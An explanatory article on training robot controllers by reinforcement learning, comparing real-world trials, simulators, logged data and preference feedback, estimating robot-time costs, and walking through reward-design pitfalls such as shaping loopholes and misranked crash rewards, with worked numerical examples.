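# Learning robot control from real-world trials or from preference feedback: safety, cost and trade-offs

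## Two separate choices: where the experience comes from and how good behaviour is specified

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a rule scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Roboticists use it for motions that are hard to program by hand, such as walking over rough ground or fitting one part into another. But trials on a physical machine take time and can cause damage, and the scoring rule is harder to write than it sounds. Preference-based reinforcement learning addresses the second problem by using human judgements. A person compares two recordings of the robot and picks the better one, and the controller is trained from many such choices.

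Methods that need no scoring formula often still need trials. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) list the lack of interaction with the environment and the lack of a reward as two obstacles, and remark that researchers rarely tackle them together. Someone choosing a training method therefore has to decide both where the robot's experience comes from and how to specify good behaviour, and settling one mostly leaves the other open.

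### A robot arm and a plug

A robot arm might have to push a plug into a socket, with a controller that decides what to do ten times a second. The *state* is the whole physical situation at each decision, including the joint angles, the positions of the plug and socket, and the forces between them. The sensors capture only part of the state, called an *observation*, because the camera can't see the pins once the plug covers the socket. Many papers use "state" for both. The *action* is the command sent to the motors, such as moving the gripper two millimetres forward. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Most training algorithms keep some randomness in the policy so that the arm occasionally tries a push it otherwise wouldn't.

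A *rollout*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is the full record of one run of the policy, which ends when the plug is in or the time is up. A *segment* is a short clip of a rollout. The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the rollout. Suppose the designer sets the reward to −0.1 per step, plus 10 when the plug seats. The return is then 10 − 4 = 6 for an insertion that takes 40 steps, 5 for one that takes 50, and 3 for one that takes 70. If the arm scrapes around the socket for 100 steps without finding it, the return is −10.

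The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return, because two runs of the same policy will produce different rollouts. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this goal as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where π is the policy, R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the 10 points for seating the plug at step 40 add about 6.7 to the return.

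In that search, the algorithm uses experience to learn how the world responds to an action, and the objective to evaluate how good the outcome is.

### Four sources of experience

The robot arm is the obvious source of experience. Real trials have the right physics by definition, but they take up robot time, need supervision and wear out plugs.

A simulator computes the physics instead. It can run many copies of the task at once without breaking anything, but the policy then has to work on the real arm. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) note in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this transfer is hard even with an accurate simulator. Plug insertion is a difficult case because it depends heavily on friction and on contact between tight-fitting parts.

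Recorded data are rollouts that somebody logged earlier, perhaps while steering the arm by hand or running an older controller. Training on them does not require moving the robot, but they cannot be used to learn what a harder push would have done unless the log contains such pushes. This is the problem of coverage.

The last source is a learned model of the world, a network trained on recorded rollouts to predict the next state from the current state and action. A new policy can then practise inside the model as it would in a simulator. The model's predictions are least reliable where data are sparse, so Pace and colleagues keep every model that fits the data about equally well and penalise behaviour on which those models disagree.

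The usual shorthand is *online* learning, which gathers new rollouts during training, and *offline* learning, which uses a fixed set.

### Four sources of the objective

A hand-written reward is a formula like the one for the plug. Yu and colleagues give a standard example from simulated robotics, in which a walking figure's reward is the sum of terms for survival and forward movement, minus a penalty for control effort.

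A success label is simpler. It is 1 if the plug is in and 0 if it is not, and a contact sensor or a person can supply it. Its drawback, as Yu and colleagues note, is that it is sparse. An untrained arm that never seats the plug by luck receives only zeros, which do not distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was far off.

With demonstrations, a person shows the arm what to do. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions directly, as an ordinary prediction problem, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward that would explain them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the weaknesses of inferring rewards this way: demonstrations are generally consistent with more than one reward, good ones are not always available, the trained policy struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often demonstrate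 behaviour that differs from what they would want from a machine.

Comparisons require less skill because the annotator only has to say which of two segments or rollouts is better. A person who could never steer the arm through the insertion can still judge one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it.

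A pick is not a number, though, and most training algorithms want numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each rollout has some hidden return and that the annotator picks the higher one more reliably as the gap grows:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(return of A − return of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

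The 40-step insertion has a return of 6 and the 50-step one has a return of 5. With this difference of 1, the model predicts that the annotator prefers the faster insertion 73% of the time. When the 40-step insertion is compared with the 70-step one, the difference is 3 and the prediction rises to 95%. If the returns are equal, it is 50%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

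The formula uses only the difference between returns, so adding 100 to every return changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies. Scale does matter, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the first pair differ by 10 and turns a 73% preference into near certainty. The scale of the rewards therefore implies how consistent the annotator is assumed to be. Real annotators also make mistakes on easy pairs, and Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random. This correction lowers the 95% above to about 91% and prevents the prediction for any pair from exceeding 95%.

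A more basic assumption is that one number is enough to rate each rollout. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that such a number is guaranteed to exist only if every pair is comparable. If an annotator cannot rank a quick insertion that scratches the socket against a slow, clean one, that guarantee no longer holds.

### Crossing the two

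Most sources of experience can be combined with most ways of specifying the objective. For example, an early preference method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) needs no simulator. The robot runs each candidate policy while an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The table gives one example of each pairing.

| Experience from | Hand-written reward | Success label | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
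|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | Soft actor-critic, which reuses earlier rollouts | – | DAgger, in which an expert corrects the running policy | Preference-based Policy Learning, Akrour and colleagues |
| Simulator | TRPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy | Goal-conditioned learning with a 0/1 reward | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Reward network fitted to judged clips, Christiano and colleagues |
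| Recorded data | Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of logged actions | – | Behavioural cloning | OPRL, Shin and colleagues |
| Learned model | MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions | – | – | Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues |

A dash means that none of the examples here fits that cell, though a method could. For example, an arm that tries to insert the plug on real hardware and gets its 1 or 0 from a contact sensor would belong in the top row under success labels. Some methods can also be used outside the row they are listed in, as DAgger and soft actor-critic are when they run in simulators.

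Every row has an entry in the comparisons column, so knowing that a method is preference-based is not enough to tell how much robot time it needs. The simulator entry used the most interaction. Christiano and colleagues trained policies for Atari video games from 5,500 human comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the annotators saw at most 275,000 steps of play, while the policies ran for 50 million, about 180 times as many. At the normal 15 steps a second, that is about 926 hours of play, against roughly five hours of labelling. This approach makes economic sense when interaction is far cheaper than human attention, as it is in a game emulator. That may not be true of a physical arm, which cannot run faster than real time and often needs someone standing by. In that case, collecting fewer labels reduces only the smaller part of the cost.

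Preference methods usually need interaction at two points. First, as Shin and colleagues point out, someone has to produce the two behaviours that the annotator compares, ordinarily by running them on the robot or in a good simulator. Then the policy usually needs fresh rollouts to improve according to the learned preferences. Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL, avoids both by replaying clips from an existing log for comparison and training the policy on the same log. Wirth and colleagues describe repeatedly generating new trajectories as the typical process and a single offline pass as a variant. Of the five earlier preference methods that Pace and colleagues compare with their own, two work offline.

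Reward-based learning can also work without new trials. Offline reinforcement learning, as usually defined, is reward-based and learns from a log that includes a reward for each step. For example, *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) draws pairs of clips from D4RL, a public collection of logged control data, and attaches synthetic preference labels to them. As a baseline, it trains a standard offline algorithm on the same states and actions with the true rewards. Neither method collects new rollouts, and the two differ only in their objective.

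The word "interactive" can refer to the person or to the robot, which adds some confusion. OPRL picks its questions one after another, choosing pairs on which its current reward estimates disagree, so a person has to be available while it trains, but the robot can stay switched off.

A project can also start in one cell and finish in another. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) first clones a policy from recorded expert demonstrations, then generates new rollouts for comparison, using only policies that behave much like the clone. Its theoretical bound on regret, the performance lost while learning online, shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. For the plug, this approach would mean an hour or two of guided insertions, then comparisons on an arm that already gets near the socket.

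### What "reward-free" means

Three different ideas share this label, and they have quite different consequences for robot time.

Macuglia and colleagues use "reward-free" to mean that the learner gets demonstrations and comparisons but never a numerical score. Their second stage still runs new rollouts, so a method that is reward-free in this sense can involve any amount of interaction.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses "reward-free" in a different sense, because the learner does get a reward, but only after it has finished exploring. It first explores an environment without a reward, trying to reach every state that any policy could reach with reasonable probability. It is then given one or many reward functions and must compute a near-optimal policy for each without collecting more data. This takes more interaction than learning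 for one known reward. For a task with S distinct states, the number of exploratory episodes grows with S² rather than S. If the plug task had 1,000 distinct states, exploring without a reward could take on the order of a thousand times as many episodes. That can still be worthwhile for a designer who expects to rewrite the reward many times.

A looser use of the term covers representation learning on unlabelled data. A network trains on robot video or sensor logs without rewards, for example by predicting the next frame, and learns a compact description of the camera images. This doesn't produce a policy by itself, so a later stage must still supply an objective.

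When choosing a training route, it is most useful to take "reward-free" in its plain sense of training without a hand-written reward or numerical reward labels. This definition doesn't specify how often the robot must move.

### From 2011 to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently at the same European machine-learning conference in 2011. Akrour and colleagues came from robotics and wanted to avoid depending on simulators. In their method, an expert's rankings train an estimate of how good a policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to build its next candidate. They tested it on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues' *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) addressed applications that lack natural numerical rewards, and trained a model to rank the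 available actions by how promising they are. The first group's follow-up, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012), added active selection of what to show the expert.

These early systems were small. Christiano and colleagues describe the follow-up work by Akrour's group as covering continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and small discrete ones, with rewards built from hand-coded features. Their 2017 paper replaced those features with deep networks and moved to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. People compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories, which let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. In December 2017, a survey by Wirth and colleagues put the existing methods into one framework, sorting them by whether they use the comparisons to learn a policy directly, a model of which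 option the expert would prefer, or a numerical utility.

The more familiar name today, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came later, through language models. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the wider term because it also includes corrections, ratings and written advice. The journal version of their survey covers control and robotics most fully, as the fields where many of the fundamental techniques began.

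## Estimating what learning on a physical robot costs

Every real trial takes robot time and usually a person to supervise it, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. Parts wear out or break, the arm can damage its surroundings, and a production-line robot makes nothing while it trains. A preference method that runs new rollouts has the same costs, plus labelling.

### Hours, resets and people

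Time is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose the plug-inserting arm needs one million control steps. At ten steps a second, that is 100,000 seconds, or 27.8 hours of motion. If an episode lasts 20 seconds, the arm needs 5,000 episodes. After each one, somebody has to pull the plug out, put it back at the start and restart the arm. If each reset takes 30 seconds, the resets add 150,000 seconds, or 41.7 hours. The whole run then takes 69.4 hours, 60% of which is spent on resets.

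Faster resets can therefore save more time than a better algorithm. A fixture that resets the plug in five seconds halves the total to 34.7 hours. Longer episodes also save time because they require fewer resets. With 60-second episodes and 30-second resets, the same million steps take 41.7 hours. Step counts alone are a poor guide to total time, since a robot that runs at 50 steps a second completes a million in 5.6 hours, excluding resets.

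The other costs mostly scale with these numbers. One attendant who stays for all 69.4 hours works almost nine eight-hour days. If the arm normally assembles 40 parts an hour, its owner gives up nearly 2,800 parts. If a socket lasts 1,000 insertions and every episode ends with an insertion, the run wears out five sockets. Breakage is harder to budget for because hardly anyone has measured how likely it is.

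### From 580,000 grasps to 90 episodes

Early results suggested that only large laboratories could afford to train robots on real-world trials. In 2018, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues trained QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects from camera images, on 580,000 real grasp attempts. Even at five seconds each, these attempts would take one robot about 800 hours, so the team ran several robots at once.

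A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester listed nine obstacles in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. A learner gets few samples from the live system, or has only logs from an older controller. Real systems have many state and action dimensions, constraints that the learner must not violate, sensors that miss part of the state, and delays between an action and its effect. The policy must choose actions at the system's control rate. Rewards are often vague or mix several aims, and operators want to understand what the controller is doing.

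Recent methods have made the most visible progress on the shortage of samples, largely by using demonstrations, pretraining or human intervention so that the robot doesn't have to learn from scratch.

**HIL-SERL** (Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine, 2025) combines demonstrations with trial and error while an operator watches the arm in real time. The operator steers the arm out of deadlocks and unsafe positions, and the algorithm learns from these corrections and the robot's own attempts.

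Three other teams have since run HIL-SERL on their own tasks, with very different results. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave HIL-SERL 20 demonstrations per task and measured how long it had to train to succeed in 50 out of 50 test runs. Inserting a USB connector took 6 minutes, inserting a plug 8, and hanging a spoon on a hook 70. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used HIL-SERL on five tasks. It averaged 81% success, with the operator controlling the arm for 34.3% of the training steps. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried HIL-SERL on a real task, hanging a snack packet on a rack, and a simulated one, placing a bowl on a plate. It never succeeded at either, although the operator was in control more than 90% of the time.

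Task length probably explains much of this spread. Liu and colleagues started the gripper 10 to 20 cm from its target, always from the same position. Zhao and colleagues' tasks last up to a minute, and they allowed only tens of episodes, which they consider far too few for a policy that starts from scratch. HIL-SERL does not start entirely from scratch, because its image-processing network is already trained. The training times also exclude the time spent recording the 20 demonstrations.

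**AutoSERL**, Liu and colleagues' own method, replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. As an episode proceeds, a window slides along the demonstrated path. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner moves it to within 5 mm of that point, unless this would take it backwards along the path. If the arm stalls near the object for 20 steps, the planner moves it to a safe earlier point and replays the demonstrated motion up to contact. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the rules switch off and training continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

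AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on all six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. On the three hanging tasks, it needed 25 to 35 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed 48 to 70. Both methods took equally long to train on plug insertion and drawer opening, and HIL-SERL was two minutes faster on the USB connector task. SERL, the predecessor of both methods, was given 20 demonstrations and trained for as long as AutoSERL, but it succeeded in only 20 out of 50 trials on its best task and in none on four others.

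Nobody had to steer the arm, but people still labelled the outcomes by hand to provide the reward. The minutes also exclude the work of choosing the recovery points and setting the distance thresholds. The choice of threshold matters, since smaller and larger ones both did worse on the plug task. The starting position was fixed in the main comparison. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues moved the plug by up to 3 cm in each direction and left the automatic interventions on throughout training. AutoSERL still learned faster and more steadily than SERL.

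**BEE.** Zhao and colleagues start from a much more capable policy, π0.5. It is an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task and then freeze it. A small network learns to adjust the VLA's actions. Another learns from the operator's corrections how a person would change each action, and how consistent those changes are for each joint. The adjusted action has to stay close to the human correction where corrections are consistent, but the algorithm can search more widely for a better action where they vary.

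Each method in the comparison got 90 episodes on each of three real tasks. For BEE, about 20 of these were episodes of corrections recorded in advance, and 70 took place during training. BEE's success rate rose from 90% to 100% at plugging in a phone charger, from 0% to 85% at hanging the snack packet, and from 37% to 90% at aligning a cloth with a frame. RL Token, a similar method that treats corrections less selectively, reached 58%, 22% and 73% on the same tasks. On the charger task, RL Token needed about three times as much online data to reach 97%. An operator watched all of BEE's training and took over for 12%, 17% and 65% of the steps on the three tasks.

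Ninety episodes of at most a minute each take at most an hour and a half of robot motion. But the starting policy had already been trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. At 30 to 60 seconds each, these add 1.7 to 15 hours on the robot, not counting π0.5's original pretraining. For the charger and the cloth, reinforcement learning also covered only the final, precise phase, and the success rates count only that phase.

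**RECAP.** The largest of these efforts comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, begin with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. After fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the target task, they run a procedure called RECAP, which they can repeat as often as they like:

1. The robot attempts the task, in some runs with an expert who can take over. People label each run as a success or a failure.
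2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software compares that prediction before an action and 50 steps after it, which shows whether the robot made better progress than expected. It tags the action positive or negative accordingly, and always tags human corrections positive.
4. The policy trains on all the data, including the failures, with the tag as an extra input. When the robot then performs the task, the software always supplies the positive tag.

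This lets the policy learn from bad runs without copying them. The table shows how much data the team collected, and its last column is an estimate of robot time. The estimate assumes that every run lasted as long as the evaluation rules allowed, and it excludes time spent on resets.

| Task | Autonomous runs | Runs with corrections | Time limit per run | Estimated robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
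| T-shirts and shorts, each round | 300 | 0 | 200 s | 17 hours |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 s | 102 hours |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 200 s | 47 hours |
| Box assembly, each round | 600 | 360 | 600 s | 160 hours |

Another reason the box figures are uncertain is that the paper describes the 600 runs as autonomous in the main text but as demonstrations in the appendix. Demonstrations would mean far more human work.

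Training on the robot data more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and the team ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight. Box assembly took place at a real deployment site. Throughput there fell after the first round of training, which a factory would have to count as lost production, then doubled by the end of the second.

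The fall from 580,000 grasps to 90 episodes overstates the saving, because QT-Opt learned to pick up objects it had never seen, while AutoSERL learned only one insertion from one starting position. BEE and RECAP also rely on earlier training that somebody paid for. Buyers who can download a suitable VLA don't have to pay for that training again, so the low figure is roughly right for them. Someone with an unusual robot, or a task far from anything in the pretraining data, will probably have to pay more of the original cost.

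### Human interventions

The immediate benefit of an operator taking over is protection. Zhao and colleagues' operator stepped in whenever the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from. Safety filters, which block dangerous commands whatever the policy proposes, can provide some of this protection, but they do not show the robot how to finish the task. An intervention does, and it also records a recovery that random exploration would rarely find.

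The obvious cost of having people correct the robot is their labour. Liu and colleagues also point to fatigue and uneven reaction times, both of which get worse as training goes on. The corrections can also be poor training data. Amin and colleagues describe taking over as disruptive, and doubt that even experts can correct subtle things such as overall speed. They used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because it is hard to correct a policy that works nearly as fast as the person collecting the data. On the charger task, Zhao and colleagues found that the spread of the operator's corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent. When they used DAgger to imitate the corrections as they were, the policy's success rate fell from 90% to 63%.

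UniIntervene is designed to automate most of this. It predicts what the scene will look like after the current action and uses that prediction to estimate how far the task has progressed. If the estimate stalls or falls over several steps, the software takes control. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar failure, picks a good state that the robot reached later in that run, and steers the robot towards it.

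Deng and colleagues added this to HIL-SERL on their five tasks. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, with a clear drop on every task. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but each figure comes from only 100 test runs, so the difference could be chance. An alternative that reacts to predicted failures cut human control to 24.6%, with 77% success. The savings also depend on earlier human work, because the memory consists of past interventions. Deng and colleagues expect to keep a human for rare or unsafe failures that the memory does not cover.

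All of these percentages measure how long an operator had their hands on the controls, not how long they had to be there. At 34.3%, an operator steers for about 21 minutes of every hour the robot moves, and at 14.6% for about 9. If the same person has to watch for the remaining 51 minutes in case something goes wrong, the wage bill stays the same. Automation saves labour only once the operator can rely on the alarm enough to leave the room or look after several robots. A low intervention rate is promising, but it is weak evidence that the alarm is reliable.

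Another way to cut the cost is to learn more from each correction. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues' *OOPSIERECOVER* (2026), the operator corrects the robot and explains why, for example because a mug should stay upright while the arm puts it down. A vision-language model turns this into a small cost function with a condition for when it applies, and the software checks the function against the recorded correction. The VLA's weights don't change. When the condition is met, the robot considers several actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. With three to six corrections per real task, it completed 61% of the task stages on average, compared with 35% for the next-best method. The approach looks less suited to a plug that jams, because the cost functions describe positions and shapes but not contact forces.

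### Damage and injury

There appear to be no systematic figures on broken hardware or injuries during robot learning. Liu and colleagues warn that uncontrolled motion can damage the robot or cause collisions, but give no counts. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for maintenance and repair, so their robots evidently needed some, but they report no repair rate or cost.

Deng and colleagues argue that the main problem with supervised robot learning is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. That is plausible for their tabletop tasks, but an operator stood ready to prevent crashes, so an absence of damage would be weak evidence that an unsupervised robot rarely breaks things.

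A planner can still estimate the expected cost of damage by multiplying training hours by the chance of an accident per hour and the cost of one accident. For the 69.4-hour run, a 1% chance per hour and $3,000 per accident give about $2,080. The 1% figure is a guess, and a short pilot does little to improve it. Ten hours without an accident are statistically compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 per hour, which would mean about 20 accidents over the full run. It is sensible to assume a pessimistic rate at first and to log every emergency stop and replaced part.

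### The case for real trials

Real trials are worth running mainly because they record things that existing data often lack. Contact is the clearest example. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned model picked up an eggplant 95% of the time, but inserted a flexible tube only 30% of the time and a memory module only 10%. HIL-SERL, which practised on the robot, succeeded 60% of the time with the tube and 85% with the memory module. Someone who demonstrates an insertion well rarely jams the part, so the recordings contain few examples of how to free one. Preference labels do not solve this coverage problem, because comparing runs without jams will not teach the arm to free a jammed part.

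Trials also expose the policy's own mistakes. A small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it is more likely to make another. Amin and colleagues tested this with a T-shirt laid out so that their demonstration-trained model often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, without any corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous runs and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

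A robot that practises can also outperform the demonstration it learned from. Liu and colleagues gave AutoSERL a deliberately clumsy demonstration of plug insertion that took 99 steps. The first policy to pass all 50 tests took 54 steps.

Deng and colleagues' comparison does not show whether more demonstrations could have achieved the same for less money, because HIL-SERL had robot time that the fine-tuned VLA did not. Zhao and colleagues' charger task is a fairer test. DAgger and BEE started from the same policy and got the same 90 episodes with an operator on hand. DAgger, which learned only by imitation, ended at 63%, and BEE, which also learned from the outcomes of its own attempts, reached 100%. This is one task in one laboratory, but it suggests that practice on the robot can add something that copying a person does not.

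## Writing a reward function and checking it

An engineer writing a reward function starts with what the robot can measure. For the plug, that might be whether a contact sensor registers a seated plug, how many steps have passed, and how hard the gripper is pressing. The engineer gives each measurement a weight, trains a policy on the weighted sum and watches how the robot behaves. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer changes a weight or adds a term and trains again. Each round can take hours on a physical arm, so it helps to find mistakes before training.

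### Three rollouts and one weight

The plug reward used so far gives 10 points for seating the plug and −0.1 per step. Suppose a careful insertion takes 70 steps and presses on the socket with 5 newtons for 20 of them. A slam takes 30 steps, three of them at 40 newtons, and scratches the socket. The return is 3 for the careful insertion and 7 for the slam, so training would favour the slam.

The natural fix is to subtract a penalty for every newton of contact force at every step. Summed over the contact steps, the force is 100 newtons for the careful insertion and 120 newtons for the slam. In a third rollout, the arm hovers in front of the socket until time runs out after 100 steps. It touches nothing, so its return is −10 whatever the size of the penalty.

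| Rollout | Penalty 0.05 per newton | Penalty 0.15 | Penalty 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insertion | −2 | −12 | −22 |
| Slam | 1 | −11 | −23 |
| Hovering | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At a weight of 0.05, which looks reasonable, the slam still ranks first. At 0.15, hovering ranks first and the careful insertion last. At 0.25, the careful insertion beats the slam, but hovering beats both. No weight puts the careful insertion first, because the slam beats it at any weight below 0.2 and hovering wins at any weight above 0.13. The problem is the force term itself, which sums force over time and so penalizes a long gentle touch much like a short blow.

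If the reward penalises only force above 10 newtons, the careful insertion incurs no force penalty and the slam is penalised for 90 newtons. At 0.5 per newton, the careful insertion returns 3, hovering −10 and the slam −38, which is the order the engineer wants. In a tighter socket, however, a good insertion takes 50 steps and needs 15 newtons for ten of them. It returns −20, which is worse than hovering, so a policy trained on tight sockets would learn to hover instead of inserting. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raises the tight insertion to −5 and leaves the slam at −11, just below hovering.

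*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses rewards that work in the training situations the designer had in mind and checked, but can fail in others the robot meets later. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, tries to infer the true objective from it and the training situations, and plans cautiously in new situations.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

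A sparse reward, such as a success label, is easy to write but hard to learn from. Reward shaping adds points for intermediate behaviour. A common choice, as Yu and colleagues describe, is to give the robot more reward the closer it is to the goal. Even an arm that has never seated the plug can then learn that 5 cm away is better than 10 cm.

But an arm can also score highly by collecting the extra points without inserting the plug. Suppose the designer adds one point for every centimetre the plug moves closer to the socket and subtracts nothing for moving away. An arm that starts 20 cm out and inserts the plug carefully scores 3 + 20 = 23. An arm that rocks back and forth by 2 cm gains two points on every other step. After 100 steps it has 100 − 10 = 90, and the plug is still 20 cm from the socket.

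Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. The designer picks a function Φ that says how promising each state is, such as minus the distance in centimetres, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. With γ at 1, moving 2 cm closer earns two points and moving back loses them, so rocking gains nothing. With γ below 1 and a rollout that never ends, the terms cancel until only −Φ(first state) is left. Every rollout from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount.

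*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this leaves the ranking of any two behaviours unchanged if they have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some choices of Φ reverse the ranking. The proof covers tasks without a fixed end. If a time limit ends the episode, the last potential stays in the sum, so an arm that stops 1 cm short of the socket keeps 19 points of shaping for a failed attempt.

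### How often designers get it wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to write a reward and choose an algorithm for a small grid world. Most were graduate students and seven were undergraduates, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. The simulated agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

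Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. All but one participant shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success.

The main cause was that participants tended to rate each situation separately. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and the other two situations fell in between. The resulting reward function gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

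Booth and colleagues also found that participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had tried another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In separate computer experiments, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent performed after training on them. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate produced an almost unrelated ranking. A robotics team that switches algorithms late in a project should therefore expect to retune its reward.

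The 53% figure doesn't transfer directly to robots. A professional would have more than an hour to notice an agent that never leaves the water. But the participants' rewards contained only four numbers, far fewer than most robot rewards, and the participants knew exactly how the researchers would score success.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers on training driving policies with reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the authors. Thirteen of the 19 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

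Knox and colleagues then compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, which anyone would consider worse. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. The other two ranked the pair correctly but still set a very low standard for safety. Under the strictest, driving would score higher than staying parked even for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the rate the researchers roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

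These were research systems, and one drove in a racing game. A small collision penalty also has a practical purpose, because a large one can teach a clumsy early policy to stand still, much as the plug arm learned to hover. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. They accept trial and error when the designer is adjusting shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, or when watching a policy changes the designer's idea of the task.

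### Checks before training

The parked-car test needs no training, only two rollouts and an opinion about which is better. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced, extends it to many pairs. A person ranks some rollouts, the reward ranks the same ones by return, and the coefficient measures how far the two agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

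P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for full agreement.

Suppose the engineer ranks the careful insertion first, hovering second and the slam last. With the penalty of 0.05 on all contact force, the reward's ranking agrees with the engineer's on one pair out of three, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. With a penalty of 0.5 on force above 10 newtons, the rankings agree on all three pairs and the coefficient is 1. But this second reward failed on tight sockets, and no ranking of these three rollouts could have revealed that. The rollouts have to include the situations in which the reward might fail.

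Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting clearly different behaviours, for instance from policies partly trained on different rewards. In the same hungry-and-thirsty grid world, scores from 12 rollouts closely tracked scores from 1,200. A robot that can fail in more ways will probably need more than 12. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automatically looks for situations that reveal flaws in a reward. In tests with simulated designers of a driving reward, the situations it chose helped more than random or difficult-looking ones. In one useful case, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

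Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the grid world. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the expert ranking came from the task's own score, so it was cleaner than a real person's would be.

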